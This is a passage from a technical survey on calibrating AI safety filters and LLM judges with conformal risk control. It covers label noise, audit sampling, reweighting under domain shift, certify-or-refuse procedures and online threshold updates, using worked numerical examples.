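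*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds a pass-or-fail test on the same relationship. It converts the limit on the true rate into a limit on the judged rate, here 4% + 56% × 20% = 15.2%, then subtracts a margin for the uncertainty in all three measured rates. To pass, the publisher would need a judged rate under 11.8%, or a true rate of about 14%. With the 200 human labels alone, it would pass with up to 30 wrong removals, or 15%. So this judge, with its 2,000 extra verdicts, makes the certificate slightly harder to get. A judge that caught 90% of wrong removals would raise the passing true rate to about 16.5%.

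In tests on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers, the method kept the rate of wrongful certificates near the intended 5%, and it outperformed using human labels alone when the judge was good. Prediction-powered methods usually did better still. The paper claims error control at any sample size, but its theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the samples grow. The paper also acknowledges that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare.

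Safety work usually deals with rare failures. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 2% of good decisions as errors and the error budget is 1%. Most of the errors it reports will be false, and the certificate depends on knowing that 2% very accurately. Measuring it with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points takes about 4,900 human labels, which is enough to test the 1% budget directly. A judge saves the most work when budgets are looser. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses prior limits on the judge's error rates, which saves labels if the limits are right.

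An operator could also let the judge label only the cases where its uncertainty is low. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set an uncertainty threshold that limits the judge's error rate on the cases it decides. Above that threshold, the judge searches the web, and if its uncertainty remains too high, it leaves the case to a person. The certificate still has to account for the judge's remaining errors. If up to 1% of the labels are wrong, an error rate certified at 2% of all items could be as high as 3%.

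A conformal guarantee inherits these labeling errors without any visible sign. *Calibration Is Not Verification* (Rahali, Wang and Liu, 2026) limits the chance that an answer contains any unsupported claim, but the reference labels determine which claims count as unsupported. If a label wrongly marks a false claim as supported, the guarantee doesn't count that claim as an error.

### Mistakes in human labels

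Human labels also contain mistakes. Three studies from 2026 flipped calibration labels at random and measured the results against clean ones.

| Study | Labels flipped | Effect on the limited error | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues | 0% to 10% | Trials over the limit fell from 11% to none | Questions answered fell from 85% to 8.5% |
| Atabuzzaman and colleagues | 0% to 15% | Error fell from 5.4% to under 0.1% | Abstentions rose from 25% to 77% |
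| *SCOPE* | 0% to 20% | Error fell and stayed under 10% | Many settings decided almost nothing |

Salem et al. and Atabuzzaman et al. used the systems described earlier, while *SCOPE* (2026) tested judges that choose the better of two answers. Randomly flipping verdicts made all three systems more cautious because it raised the apparent error rate. If the true error rate is r and a share η of verdicts flip, the apparent rate is r + η(1 − 2r). With r at 5% and η at 10%, it is 14%, because far more correct decisions turn into apparent errors than the reverse. The system then cannot certify a 10% limit at that threshold.

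Systematic label errors could make the threshold too permissive, as Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge. People make more mistakes on hard items than on easy ones, and often on the same items the filter gets wrong. Suppose the homework helper's annotators recognized 999 harmful messages but overlooked another 60 written in slang they didn't know, and those 60 all scored below the threshold of 0.12. The filter would then miss 109 of 1,059 harmful messages, or 10.3%, although the miss rate measured on the calibration set is 4.9%.

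The filter becomes too strict when annotators mark harmless messages as harmful. If 0.5% of messages are harmful and annotators wrongly mark 1% of the harmless ones, about two-thirds of the "harmful" calibration set is harmless. To catch 95% of that set, the filter has to block most of those harmless messages and everything with similar scores. A second reader can correct these errors by checking only the messages marked harmful, about 150 in every 10,000. To find the overlooked slang, someone has to reread a random sample of the messages marked harmless, preferably someone who knows how children write.

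Statistical methods can correct for label errors only if we know how the errors arise. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) recovers the right threshold when a known share of labels has been replaced at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that human errors also distort the measured accuracy of a judge. Its correction requires known human error rates and assumes that, for a given true answer, the human and the judge err independently. This assumption fails when a text contains slang that neither understands.

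### Why appeals and reports can't replace an audit

Appeals and user reports provide labels without extra sampling, but users choose which cases to raise, so the labels can be biased. Suppose the publisher removes 300 comments, readers appeal 60 of the removals, and moderators reverse 30. Half of the appealed removals were wrong, but readers who broke no rule are probably more likely to appeal, so 50% may be too high for all removals. Dividing the 30 reversals by all 300 removals gives 10%, but this assumes that every removal nobody appealed was correct. Nobody has examined those 240 removals, so the true figure could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Checking a random sample of 100 removals would estimate it to within about ten percentage points.

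Reports of misses have the same weakness. Most users in the short-video study by De Toni and colleagues never flagged anything. A child who gets a sexual answer may be too embarrassed to tell anyone, and someone who tricks the hospital assistant into helping with theft has good reason not to report it. Users can also report only items that the filter passed and appeal only items that it blocked.

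Reweighting can correct a deliberately uneven sample, but not one made up of appeals and reports, because it needs the probability that each item received a label. Nobody knows that probability here, and for some kinds of harm it may be zero. Appeals and reports are still useful for finding new kinds of error and correcting individual decisions, but the operator should keep them out of the calibration counts.

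The operator therefore needs to audit a random share of both blocked and passed items. Suppose the publisher receives 100,000 comments in a month and blocks 4,000. It audits 10% of the blocked comments and 1% of the passed ones. That is 1,360 comments, which take about 11 hours to check at 30 seconds each. Moderators find that 120 of the 400 blocked comments were harmless, so about 30% of removals were wrong. They also find eight harmful comments among the 960 passed ones. Since they checked 1 in 100 passed comments, this suggests that about 800 harmful comments were passed.

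The publisher can estimate that the filter blocked 2,800 harmful comments and missed 800, a miss rate of 22%. But this estimate is based on only eight missed comments, so the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 11% to 36%. The publisher should label more passed comments next, especially those just below the threshold, while giving even the lowest-scoring ones some chance of being checked. The filter can keep blocking comments during the audit, because moderators can read a blocked comment without publishing it.

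## Moving a threshold to a new domain

Labels are expensive, so a company that has calibrated a filter for a comment section would like to reuse those labels when it sells the filter to a hospital. Sadhu and colleagues showed in transfer tests that copying the threshold unchanged can produce several times the intended error rate. Whether the old labels can still help depends on how the two applications differ.

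### Three kinds of shift

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps its label. Under label shift, the proportion of harmful messages changes, but harmful and harmless messages each look the same as before. Under concept shift, the correct label for the same input changes.

In a hypothetical example, a filter screens 10,000 messages, 80% in everyday language and 20% in clinical language. In each group, 10% are harmful. At a threshold of 0.30, the filter misses 25 of the 800 harmful everyday messages (3.1%) and 24 of the 200 harmful clinical ones (12%). It wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless everyday messages and 5% of the harmless clinical ones. The table shows the effect of keeping the threshold at 0.30 while other conditions change.

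| Change | Miss rate | Precision | Misses per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 85% | 49 |
| Covariate shift: clinical messages rise from 20% to 80% of traffic | 10.2% | 70% | 102 |
| Label shift: the base rate doubles to 20% | 4.9% | 93% | 98 |
| Concept shift: 300 blocked messages become acceptable and 100 passed ones become harmful | 18.6% | 58% | 149 |

The covariate shift doubles the miss rate because the filter handles clinical language badly. A shift toward everyday language would have lowered the miss rate. The label shift doesn't change the miss rate and improves precision, but it doubles the number of missed messages that moderators have to find. The concept shift nearly quadruples the miss rate, even though the filter makes the same decisions on the same messages.

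An operator can see a covariate shift in unlabelled traffic. It can also work out a new base rate without labels, provided nothing else has changed. If b is the share of messages the filter blocks, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

base rate = (b − f) / (1 − m − f).

In the example, the blocked share rises from 11.1% to 20.5%, which gives a new base rate of 20%. Concept shift cannot be detected from unlabelled traffic, because the messages and their scores stay the same. To find it, someone who knows the new policy has to read and label messages.

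### Weighted conformal risk control

If only the mix of inputs has changed, an operator can correct for it by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. The weight w(x) is how common an input x is in the new domain (the target) divided by how common it is in the old one (the source). Angelopoulos and colleagues extend CRC to use these weights. For a new item x, and a loss between 0 and 1 that never falls as the threshold rises, the threshold is

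λ̂(x) = the largest λ for which [w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)] / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)] ≤ α.

Equal weights give ordinary conformal risk control (CRC). With the correct weights, the expected loss on the next item from the target domain is at most α.

Suppose the comment section and the hospital both ban attempts to obtain prescription drugs illegally, and the publisher has labelled 1,000 comments that break this rule. As in the earlier example, 800 use everyday language and 200 use clinical language. At the hospital, 20% of messages are everyday and 80% are clinical. The weights are 20%/80% = 0.25 for everyday comments and 80%/20% = 4 for clinical ones. The table compares the two calculations for a 5% miss budget, and its last column uses the weight of a new clinical message.

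| Threshold | Everyday comments missed, of 800 | Clinical comments missed, of 200 | Ordinary CRC | Weighted CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 25 | 24 | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| 0.20 | 16 | 14 | 3.1% | 6.4% |
| 0.15 | 12 | 10 | 2.3% | 4.7% |
| 0.10 | 8 | 6 | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Ordinary CRC would set the threshold at 0.30, which gives a miss rate of about 10% at the hospital. Weighted CRC sets it at 0.15, where the weighted losses add up to 12 × 0.25 + 10 × 4 = 43 and the result is (43 + 4)/(1,000 + 4), or 4.7%.

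The weights come from all messages, harmful or not, but they also work for a limit on misses. If each kind of message keeps its label, a kind that becomes four times as common produces four times as many harmful messages. Any constant factor in the weights cancels in the formula.

Because the formula includes the weight w(x), a clinical message can get a slightly lower threshold than an everyday one. In their work on phone agents, Feng and colleagues avoid this by using the largest weight for every new item. This produces a single threshold at least as strict as any the formula would give.

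Under label shift, the publisher's limit on misses per message requires weighting each example by its label. The method of Angelopoulos and colleagues allows this if the weights are known and bounded. The operator multiplies each loss by its weight, then runs CRC with the largest possible weighted loss in place of the extra 1. If the base rate doubles from 10% to 20%, harmful examples get a weight of 2 and harmless ones get about 0.89.

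Bai and Jin weight the e-values in SCoRE, their selective prediction method, in a similar way. If the weights are known, the average loss from automatic decisions stays within its limit under covariate shift.

### Estimating the weights

The simplest estimate compares how often a few groups appear in the new data and in the calibration set. Feng and colleagues weight each calibration example by its app's share of recent unlabelled activity divided by that app's share of the calibration set, and they clip extreme weights. They present this as an extra precaution and don't claim that it restores the exact guarantee.

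When messages don't fall into obvious groups, an operator can train a classifier to tell source messages from target messages. If the training data has equal numbers of both and the classifier gives a message probability p of coming from the target, the message's weight is p/(1 − p). A message with an 80% probability gets a weight of 4. Unequal sample sizes multiply all the weights by a constant, which normally cancels.

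The sample-size factor in the weights stops cancelling if the operator clips the weights or fixes the new item's weight. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does both without correcting for sample size, and acknowledges the problem. It also calibrates only on harmless examples, while every example after the shift is harmful. Reweighting the inputs cannot correct for that because the calibration set contains no harmful examples to weight more heavily.

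*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) notes that weighted CRC's guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, as ordinary CRC's does, and that it requires the true weights. Estimated weights add an error that the formula doesn't include. Aldirawi and colleagues show that, for a loss between 0 and 1 at a fixed threshold, this error is at most the average absolute error in the weights. If the hospital's true share of clinical messages were 85% instead of 80%, that bound would be 10 percentage points, but the miss rate at a threshold of 0.15 would rise only from 4.3% to about 4.5%.

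Weighting also fails when the old domain has no examples of something common in the new one. If nurses paste in medication charts and no reader ever posted one, there are no examples to weight. Coarse groups can hide the same problem, since a reader's comment about a prescription and a nurse's question about one may both count as clinical but get quite different scores.

Weighting can make the threshold worse when there is concept shift. The publisher might label a question about a fatal dose as harmful when the hospital would allow it. The publisher's labels are most likely to be wrong for the hospital on clinical comments, and weighting counts each of those comments four times.

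Without usable weights, the loss in the new domain can only be bounded loosely. For independent examples, ordinary CRC's expected loss there is at most α plus the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the two domains in the probability of any event. In the example, clinical messages go from 20% to 80% of the harmful traffic, so this distance is 60 percentage points, but the miss rate rose by only about five points. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a bound for more general data, but it adds up the distances over all calibration examples. With 1,000 examples, it no longer limits the loss once each distance reaches 0.1%.

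### How uneven weights reduce the effective sample size

Weighting makes a few examples count for a lot, so the result depends more on chance. Effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give an estimate as precise as the weighted one. The publisher's weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,250, so the effective sample size is 1,000,000/3,250, or about 308. The table shows how quickly it falls as the domains become less alike. The last column gives the smallest miss budget that weighted CRC could meet for a clinical message, even with no misses in the calibration set.

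| Clinical share, comment section → hospital | Weights, everyday and clinical | Effective sample size | Smallest possible budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 20% | 1 and 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 20% → 80% | 0.25 and 4 | 308 | 0.4% |
| 10% → 90% | 0.11 and 9 | 123 | 0.9% |
| 1% → 99% | 0.01 and 99 | 10 | 9.0% |

In the last row, nearly all the evidence about the hospital comes from ten clinical comments. Labelling a few hundred hospital messages would be more useful than reweighting the other 990 comments.

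Large weights are an even bigger problem for losses that can either rise or fall as the threshold increases, such as the share of removals that are wrongful. Aldirawi and colleagues' main correction for these losses grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. With 1,000 examples and 100 thresholds, the correction is 5.6 percentage points without weights and 22.5 points with a maximum weight of 4. Reducing it to 5.6 points at that weight would take 16,000 examples. Clipping the weights lowers the correction but biases the estimate.

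### Controlled tests of reweighting and fresh labels

Priye and colleagues tested these repairs on CLINC, a collection of requests to a digital assistant, some outside its scope. They calibrated five models so that at least 90% of their automatic decisions would be correct, then changed the traffic in controlled ways. They repeated the test 30 times for each model. The study is useful here, although it didn't involve moderation, because the researchers knew exactly what had changed.

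First, they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%, which is a label shift. With the old thresholds, only 75.3% of automatic decisions were correct. Exact reweighting by the known change in the share raised this to 93.5%, with 45.5% of requests decided automatically. When a classifier estimated the weights instead, the system decided 68.7% of requests automatically, but only 86.7% of those decisions were correct, which is below the target.

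The exact method was rejection sampling, which keeps each calibration example with a probability proportional to its weight. The remaining examples have the new mix and equal weights, so the usual binomial test applies. But if out-of-scope requests made up 6.25% of the calibration set, as they did in the study's evaluation pool, rejection sampling would keep only 21% of the examples. Weighting all the examples instead would give an effective sample size of 51% of the calibration set, but would require a different test. Some of the fall in the automated share may therefore come from the method rather than the harder traffic.

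Priye and colleagues created a concept shift by turning some of the model's confident correct answers into errors. They left the requests unchanged, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. When they turned 5% into errors, recalibrating on fresh labels brought the share of correct decisions to 91.3%, but the automated share roughly halved, to 51.7%.

With 10% of answers turned into errors, no repetition produced a certificate. This is the right result because even the model's most confident answers would be wrong about 10% of the time, which leaves no margin below the 10% limit. Collecting more labels would give a more precise estimate of that error rate but wouldn't lower it.

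### Requiring a minimum automated share

A system can meet a limit on selective error by referring nearly every case to people. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a minimum automated share, β. The procedure must certify with high confidence that at least β of the target traffic gets an automatic decision and that at most α of those decisions are wrong. Otherwise it refuses to certify.

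The two requirements use different data. The operator estimates errors from labelled source examples, after weighting them. Measuring the automated share requires only unlabelled target messages, because the operator just counts how many would pass the confidence threshold.

The procedure works as follows.

1. Before seeing the data, list the candidate thresholds and divide the possible inputs into groups.
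2. Use part of the source and target data to estimate one weight per group.
3. On other labelled source examples, count 1 − α for an automatic error, −α for a correct automatic decision and 0 for a referral. The weighted average is at most zero exactly when selective error in the target is at most α.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on this average, with an allowance for errors in the weights. The threshold passes if the total is at most zero.
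5. On other unlabelled target messages, compute a lower confidence bound on the automated share. The threshold passes if this is at least β.
6. Among thresholds that pass both tests, use the one with the highest lower bound on the automated share. If none passes, refuse.

The amount of data needed depends on s, the gap between the required automated share β and the largest share the system could automate within its error limit α, and on κ, how far the error rate of borderline cases exceeds α. Liu and colleagues show that the number of labelled examples must grow roughly as β/(κs)² and the number of unlabelled examples as β/s². If a system could automate at most 70% of traffic, raising the required share from 60% to 65% would halve s and roughly quadruple both numbers.

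### Why unlabelled data cannot always supply the weights

Liu and colleagues also prove that no procedure can work in general if it is given only an upper limit on the weights. Their construction divides much of the traffic into a huge number of small pairs. In a hospital, each pair might be two wordings of a question about the same drug. The error limit is 50%, and the system is wrong slightly more than half the time on one wording and slightly less than half the time on the other. The two wordings are equally common in the source, but one is three times as common as the other in the target.

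The system meets its limit if the target favors the easier wording of every pair, but not if it favors the harder one. The operator can learn which wording is harder from labelled source data and which is more common from unlabelled target data, but needs both facts about the same pair to learn anything about the overall error rate. However much data the operator has, there can be so many pairs that the two samples together provide almost no evidence about that rate.

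The safe and unsafe worlds then produce almost indistinguishable data. A procedure that usually certified the safe one would also certify the unsafe one too often, so a valid procedure must usually certify neither. This holds even if no weight exceeds 2 and the safe system could automate 75% of traffic when only 50% is required.

Liu and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that the weight is the same throughout each preset group, and their guarantee depends on this assumption. In simulations that violated it, the procedure issued false certificates, and nothing in its own data revealed the problem.

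### The 1,024-case audit and a refusal on real data

Liu and colleagues tested several procedures in 1,024 simulated cases, usually repeating each case 1,000 times. The table shows how many cases received certificates and how many had a rate of false certificates that was significantly too high.

| Procedure | Cases certified | Cases with too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure, known weights | 583 | 0 |
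| Full procedure, estimated weights | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| No test of the automated share | 112 | 108 |
| Estimates with no allowance for uncertainty | 1,024 | 662 |

The full procedure issued no false certificates with either kind of weights. The other three methods don't guarantee control of both error and automated share under shift, so their failures show why the extra requirements matter but aren't evidence that the methods' own guarantees fail.

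Staying safe with estimated weights required far more data. In one setting, the version with known weights always certified with 16,384 examples, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in other details, so not all of this gap comes from estimating weights. With 1,048,576 examples, the procedure always certified with four groups, 72% of the time with eight, and never with sixteen. An operator who wants a certificate therefore has to describe the shift with very few groups, although this makes it less plausible that the weight is constant within each group.

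The simulations also show that effective sample size can be a poor predictor of how many labels certification requires. In one family of 640 simulated cases, the correlation between the two was only 0.03. A similar measure that counted only the cases decided automatically had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the number of labels, though the relationship was weaker in a second family. If a filter refers every clinical message, for example, the large weights on those messages don't affect its selective error.

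In a test on real data, Liu and colleagues calibrated two language models on questions about Wikipedia passages and moved them to questions about news articles. They required the models to answer at least 60% of questions automatically, with errors in at most 10% of those answers. The procedure refused in all 2,000 trials.

A later check with the news labels supported the refusals. At a 10% error limit, Llama-3-8B could have answered only about 5% of the questions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 21%. The version with no allowance for uncertainty approved Llama in 99.9% of its trials, although 27.8% of the automatic answers were wrong. This test shows that the procedure can refuse an unsuitable system, but not whether it would approve a suitable one on real data.

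### Resetting the threshold on harmless target examples

For false alarms, an operator may not need weights and can instead reset the threshold using harmless examples from the new domain. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*. They trained simple detectors on the internal activations of two vision-language models, using one safety benchmark, and then moved the detectors to another.

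Thresholds set for a 5% false alarm rate on the original benchmark gave rates as high as 79.5% on the new one. Zhang and colleagues then moved each threshold to the 95th percentile of the scores for harmless examples on the new benchmark. This brought the false alarm rate to between 4.2% and 5.1% for all 16 combinations of model, layer and direction of transfer, within the study's criterion of 2% to 10%.

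The close agreement was inevitable because Zhang and colleagues set the threshold and measured the result on the same harmless examples. They warn that the agreement provides "no independent estimate of deployed FPR" (the false alarm rate). In a separate test without changing benchmarks, they set thresholds on 264 to 343 harmless examples and measured false alarms on others. The rates ranged from 2.2% to 6.7%, a better indication of the spread an operator should expect. With 300 independent harmless examples and a 5% budget, CRC would give a true rate between about 3% and 7% in 90% of calibration sets.

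Resetting the thresholds barely reduced misses. At the new thresholds, the detectors still missed 86% to 94% of harmful cases on average. Even thresholds chosen using the test labels did hardly any better, because the detectors ranked items on the new benchmark little better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.67.

Detectors trained on the new benchmark caught 34% to 89% of harmful cases, but photographs that appeared in both the training and test sets inflated the higher figures. Without shared photographs, such detectors caught 30% to 41%. Training on the benchmark helped considerably, but the detectors still missed most harmful cases.

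### Deciding whether to reuse, reweight, relabel or refuse

An operator can work through the following steps before using an old threshold in a new domain.

1. Compare the policies. People who know the new policy relabel random samples of the old harmful and harmless examples. If 59 harmful examples all keep their label, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such labels would change. The harmless sample has to be much larger when harm is rare, since a change in 1% of the harmless labels could outnumber all the harmful messages. If the policies disagree, as the hospital's and the publisher's do about overdoses, go to step 4.
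2. Try to reuse the old threshold. Label a random sample from the new domain, with its size fixed in advance, and apply the exact binomial bound. For a 5% miss limit at 95% confidence, the threshold passes with no misses among 59 harmful messages or at most one among 93. This test works under any kind of shift, and with only one threshold it needs no correction for multiple testing.
3. If the old threshold fails, consider reweighting. It is reasonable when the labels still agree, a few preset groups describe the change in traffic, and each group has plenty of old examples. The operator should check the smallest budget that the weights allow, then test the new threshold on labels from the target. If both tests use the same sample, they have to share the failure probability.
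4. Otherwise, relabel. Calibrate on examples from the new domain, and use a separate sample to measure the error that the threshold doesn't limit.
5. Refuse to certify if no threshold meets both the miss and false alarm limits, or if the operator can't get enough labels. More labels can solve only a shortage of evidence. If the filter ranks the new messages badly, the operator needs to retrain or replace it. Until then, the hospital could have a pharmacist review requests instead of letting the filter decide alone.

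## Keeping a guarantee valid as traffic, models and users change

A threshold calibrated for a new domain can go out of date. For example, a homework helper's pupils move on to new subjects, the safety filter's maker releases a new version, and users learn what the filter blocks. If the operator recalibrates every month, the guarantee lapses whenever something changes in between. Online risk control instead adjusts the threshold after every labelled outcome.

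### The update rule and its bound

After each harmful message, the operator finds out whether the filter missed it. A miss lowers the threshold and a catch raises it slightly. With Lₜ equal to 1 if the filter missed the t-th harmful message and 0 if it blocked it,

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ − γ(Lₜ − α),

where γ is a step size that the operator chooses. For the homework helper, take a 5% budget and a γ of 0.02. A miss then lowers the threshold by 0.019 and a catch raises it by 0.001, so 19 catches cancel one miss. The table follows six harmful messages.

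| Message | Threshold | Score | Result | Next threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.120 | 0.45 | Blocked | 0.121 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.30 | Blocked | 0.122 |
| 3 | 0.122 | 0.08 | Missed | 0.103 |
| 4 | 0.103 | 0.11 | Blocked | 0.104 |
| 5 | 0.104 | 0.09 | Missed | 0.085 |
| 6 | 0.085 | 0.60 | Blocked | 0.086 |

The filter caught the fourth message only because the third had lowered the threshold.

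Adding up the updates over T harmful messages gives

average loss − α = (λ₁ − λ_T₊₁) / (γT).

The average can therefore exceed α by much only if the threshold falls a long way, and it has little room to fall. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so at a threshold of zero or below the filter blocks everything, misses nothing, and the threshold rises again. Its lowest possible value is −γ(1 − α), which it approaches after a miss from just above zero. So

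average loss ≤ α + [λ₁ + γ(1 − α)] / (γT).

For the homework helper, the last term is 6.95/T, so the filter will miss at most 56 of its first 1,000 harmful messages and at most 506 of its first 10,000. A similar argument at the top of the scale, where the filter passes everything, shows that the average can't stay far below 5%.

This guarantee requires neither exchangeability nor a good filter. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced the method in 2021 for binary errors, and *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extended it to graded losses. The later paper's main text leaves out the division by γ in the bound, so when the steps are small, the guarantee looks much stronger than it is.

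### Why a particular day can still go badly

The same sum works for any stretch of messages, as *PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) shows for its own version of the rule. Over K harmful messages, the miss rate minus α equals the fall in the threshold divided by Kγ. The miss rate can therefore exceed α for a day without violating the guarantee, provided the threshold has room to fall.

Suppose the threshold drifts up from 0.12 to 0.40 during a calm school term, which means the filter has missed 14 fewer messages than its budget allowed. Children then pick up a new slang term for self-harm, and messages containing it all score 0.20. The filter misses the first 11, because each miss lowers the threshold by only 0.019. If 40 such messages arrive in one day, it misses 12, or 30%, while its long-run average miss rate stays within budget.

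The operator can prevent this by capping the threshold. With a cap of 0.15, the filter would have blocked all 40 messages. The upper bound on misses still holds, because a cap can only make the filter stricter. But the filter may miss fewer than 5% of harmful messages and block more harmless ones than the budget requires.

A larger step size makes the threshold react faster and tightens the bound, but it can make the filter unusable. With γ at 100, the filter never goes a full miss over its budget. After a miss, though, the threshold drops to about −95, and the filter blocks every message, harmful or not, until it has stopped 19 more harmful ones. The operator should therefore track the false alarm rate alongside the long-run miss rate.

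Feldman and colleagues tried limiting runs of errors directly. They predicted ranges for five time series, including electricity use and road traffic, and allowed 10% of outcomes to fall outside those ranges. The overall error rate matched this target, but the errors clustered. They then used a loss that counts how many errors have occurred in a row, and limited its average to 1/9, the value an ideal model would achieve. This kept both the runs and the overall error rate within their limits.

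They also controlled two losses at once by running a separate update for each and applying the more cautious setting. In a test on estimating distances in road images, a limit on errors across the whole image still left the center badly covered in 17% of frames. Adding a 10% limit on those failures cut them to 9.9%. The homework helper could run a separate update for each topic if it gets enough labels for each.

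### Late and missing labels

The update assumes that each label arrives before the next message, but human reviewers may take days. Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, show that if every label arrives within d rounds, the average loss is within

1/(γT) + (d + 1)/T

of its target, for scores between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.02 and labels up to 200 harmful messages late, this is 25 percentage points after 1,000 messages and 0.25 points after 100,000. The long-run promise survives, but it means little for a small product.

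*Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) points out that delays can also make the threshold overshoot, because the filter makes several decisions before the first correction. Suppose the threshold is 0.12, each missed message lowers it by 0.019, and a new kind of harmful message scores 0.10. With immediate labels, the filter misses two of these messages and then blocks the rest. If the labels for five misses arrive together the next day, the threshold drops to 0.025, which could block a large share of ordinary homework questions. The paper's method instead averages labels from the same round that arrive together and adjusts the threshold once. That would lower the threshold only to 0.101, so the filter would still miss the new messages.

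*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) takes another approach, running several copies of the procedure in rotation. If labels take up to n rounds to arrive, n copies take turns handling messages, so each copy receives the label for its previous message before its next turn. But each copy learns from only 1/n of the data.

Missing labels require a different correction. If the operator labels a random 5% of messages, it can multiply each update by 20 to account for the messages it didn't label. But a single labelled miss would then lower the threshold by 0.38. Cutting γ from 0.02 to 0.001 restores the old step size, but reaching the same bound then takes 20 times as many harmful messages. The correction works only if labels are missing at random. If all the blocked harmful messages get labels but only half of the missed ones do, an observed miss rate of 5% corresponds to a true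 rate of 9.5%.

Wang and Simeone's own method is for teams that can follow only K pending cases at a time, such as patients whose outcomes take weeks to emerge. It randomly chooses how long to wait for each outcome and gives more weight to outcomes it had a smaller chance of seeing. The gap between the average loss and its target shrinks in proportion to (d/T)^(K/(K + 1)), instead of d/T when the team can follow every case. If the team can follow only one case, reducing the gap to a quarter takes 16 times as many rounds, instead of four times as many. A team can match the unlimited rate while following far fewer cases than are pending, because the K it needs grows only with the logarithm of T/d.

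### Giving recent examples more weight

An operator with a stored calibration set can also adapt by counting recent examples more heavily. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, give each example a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and choose the largest λ for which

[w₁L₁(λ) + … + wₙLₙ(λ) + 1] / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1) ≤ α.

Weights of 1 give ordinary CRC. The expected loss on the next example is at most α plus a penalty for drift:

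penalty = (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ + 1).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the sequence of examples and its distribution after example i and the next example swap places. Under exchangeability, every dᵢ is zero and the penalty disappears.

One common method multiplies each example's weight by a constant factor whenever a new example arrives. Suppose messages are independent and their distribution drifts by at most 0.01 percentage points per message. Each dᵢ is then at most twice the drift since example i. The table shows the effect of different factors when the history is long.

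| Factor per message | Total weight | Smallest possible budget | Largest drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 10% | 0.2 points |
| 0.98 | 49 | 2% | 1 point |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1% | 2 points |
| 0.999 | 999 | 0.1% | 20 points |

Discounting old examples faster reduces the penalty but leaves less evidence. With a factor of 0.99, the total weight never exceeds 99, so the operator cannot certify a budget below 1%, however much data they collect. Weighting 1,000 examples equally would instead give a penalty of up to 10 points. As Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge, the operator rarely knows the rate of drift, so the formula is more useful for choosing weights than for reporting a guaranteed error rate.

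They tested a factor of 0.99 on simulated data, with a 20% limit on the share of correct labels that a classifier missed. Both methods recalibrated at every step.

| Data | Ordinary CRC | Recent data weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 19.1% | 18.1% |
| Two sudden changes | 24.6% | 19.6% |
| Gradual drift | 22.5% | 18.2% |

Weighting brought the average loss back within the limit in both changing streams. About one point of the improvement probably comes from extra caution rather than adaptation, since weighting also lowered the loss by a point when nothing changed.

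### What drift-aware weighting adds

PromptShift-CRC gives more weight to past prompts that resemble the current one, falls back on the most recent prompts when nothing similar exists, and updates its target error level after each outcome. Before each response, it sets an upper limit on how risky the response will be, and it counts a violation when the response turns out riskier.

Opoku and Banahene prove that the long-run bound is the same for any choice of weights, so the weights can only help in the short run or by making the limits less restrictive. The table gives the violation rate in the first 150 steps after a traffic change, against a 10% target. The toxicity test used 4,000 prompts, arranged in blocks from more and less toxic sources. GPT-2 continued the prompts and a classifier scored them.

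| Method | Simulated streams | Toxicity test |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set once | 80.2% | 14.4% |
| Recent window, no online update | 31.1% | 11.4% |
| PromptShift-CRC without its online update | 21.4% | 11.2% |
| Short recent window with online update | 8.8% | 10.0% |
| PromptShift-CRC | 9.0% | 9.5% |

Most of PromptShift-CRC's improvement came from the online update. It beat the short window in the toxicity test, but so did a simple online method with a longer window, at 9.3%. In every setting, PromptShift-CRC's average violation rate was within 0.55 percentage points of the rates for simple online methods with equally restrictive limits. DtACI, an existing method that runs several step sizes at once and weights them by performance, did as well or better in most settings.

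Prompt similarity was a weak guide to risk. In the toxicity test, a prompt from the most toxic group got only 1.03 times as much weight as one from another group. Weighting similar prompts much more heavily didn't consistently help. PromptShift-CRC's one practical advantage is that the operator doesn't have to choose a window. The best window was the shortest on the simulated streams and the longest in the toxicity test, and PromptShift-CRC always did better than the worst window.

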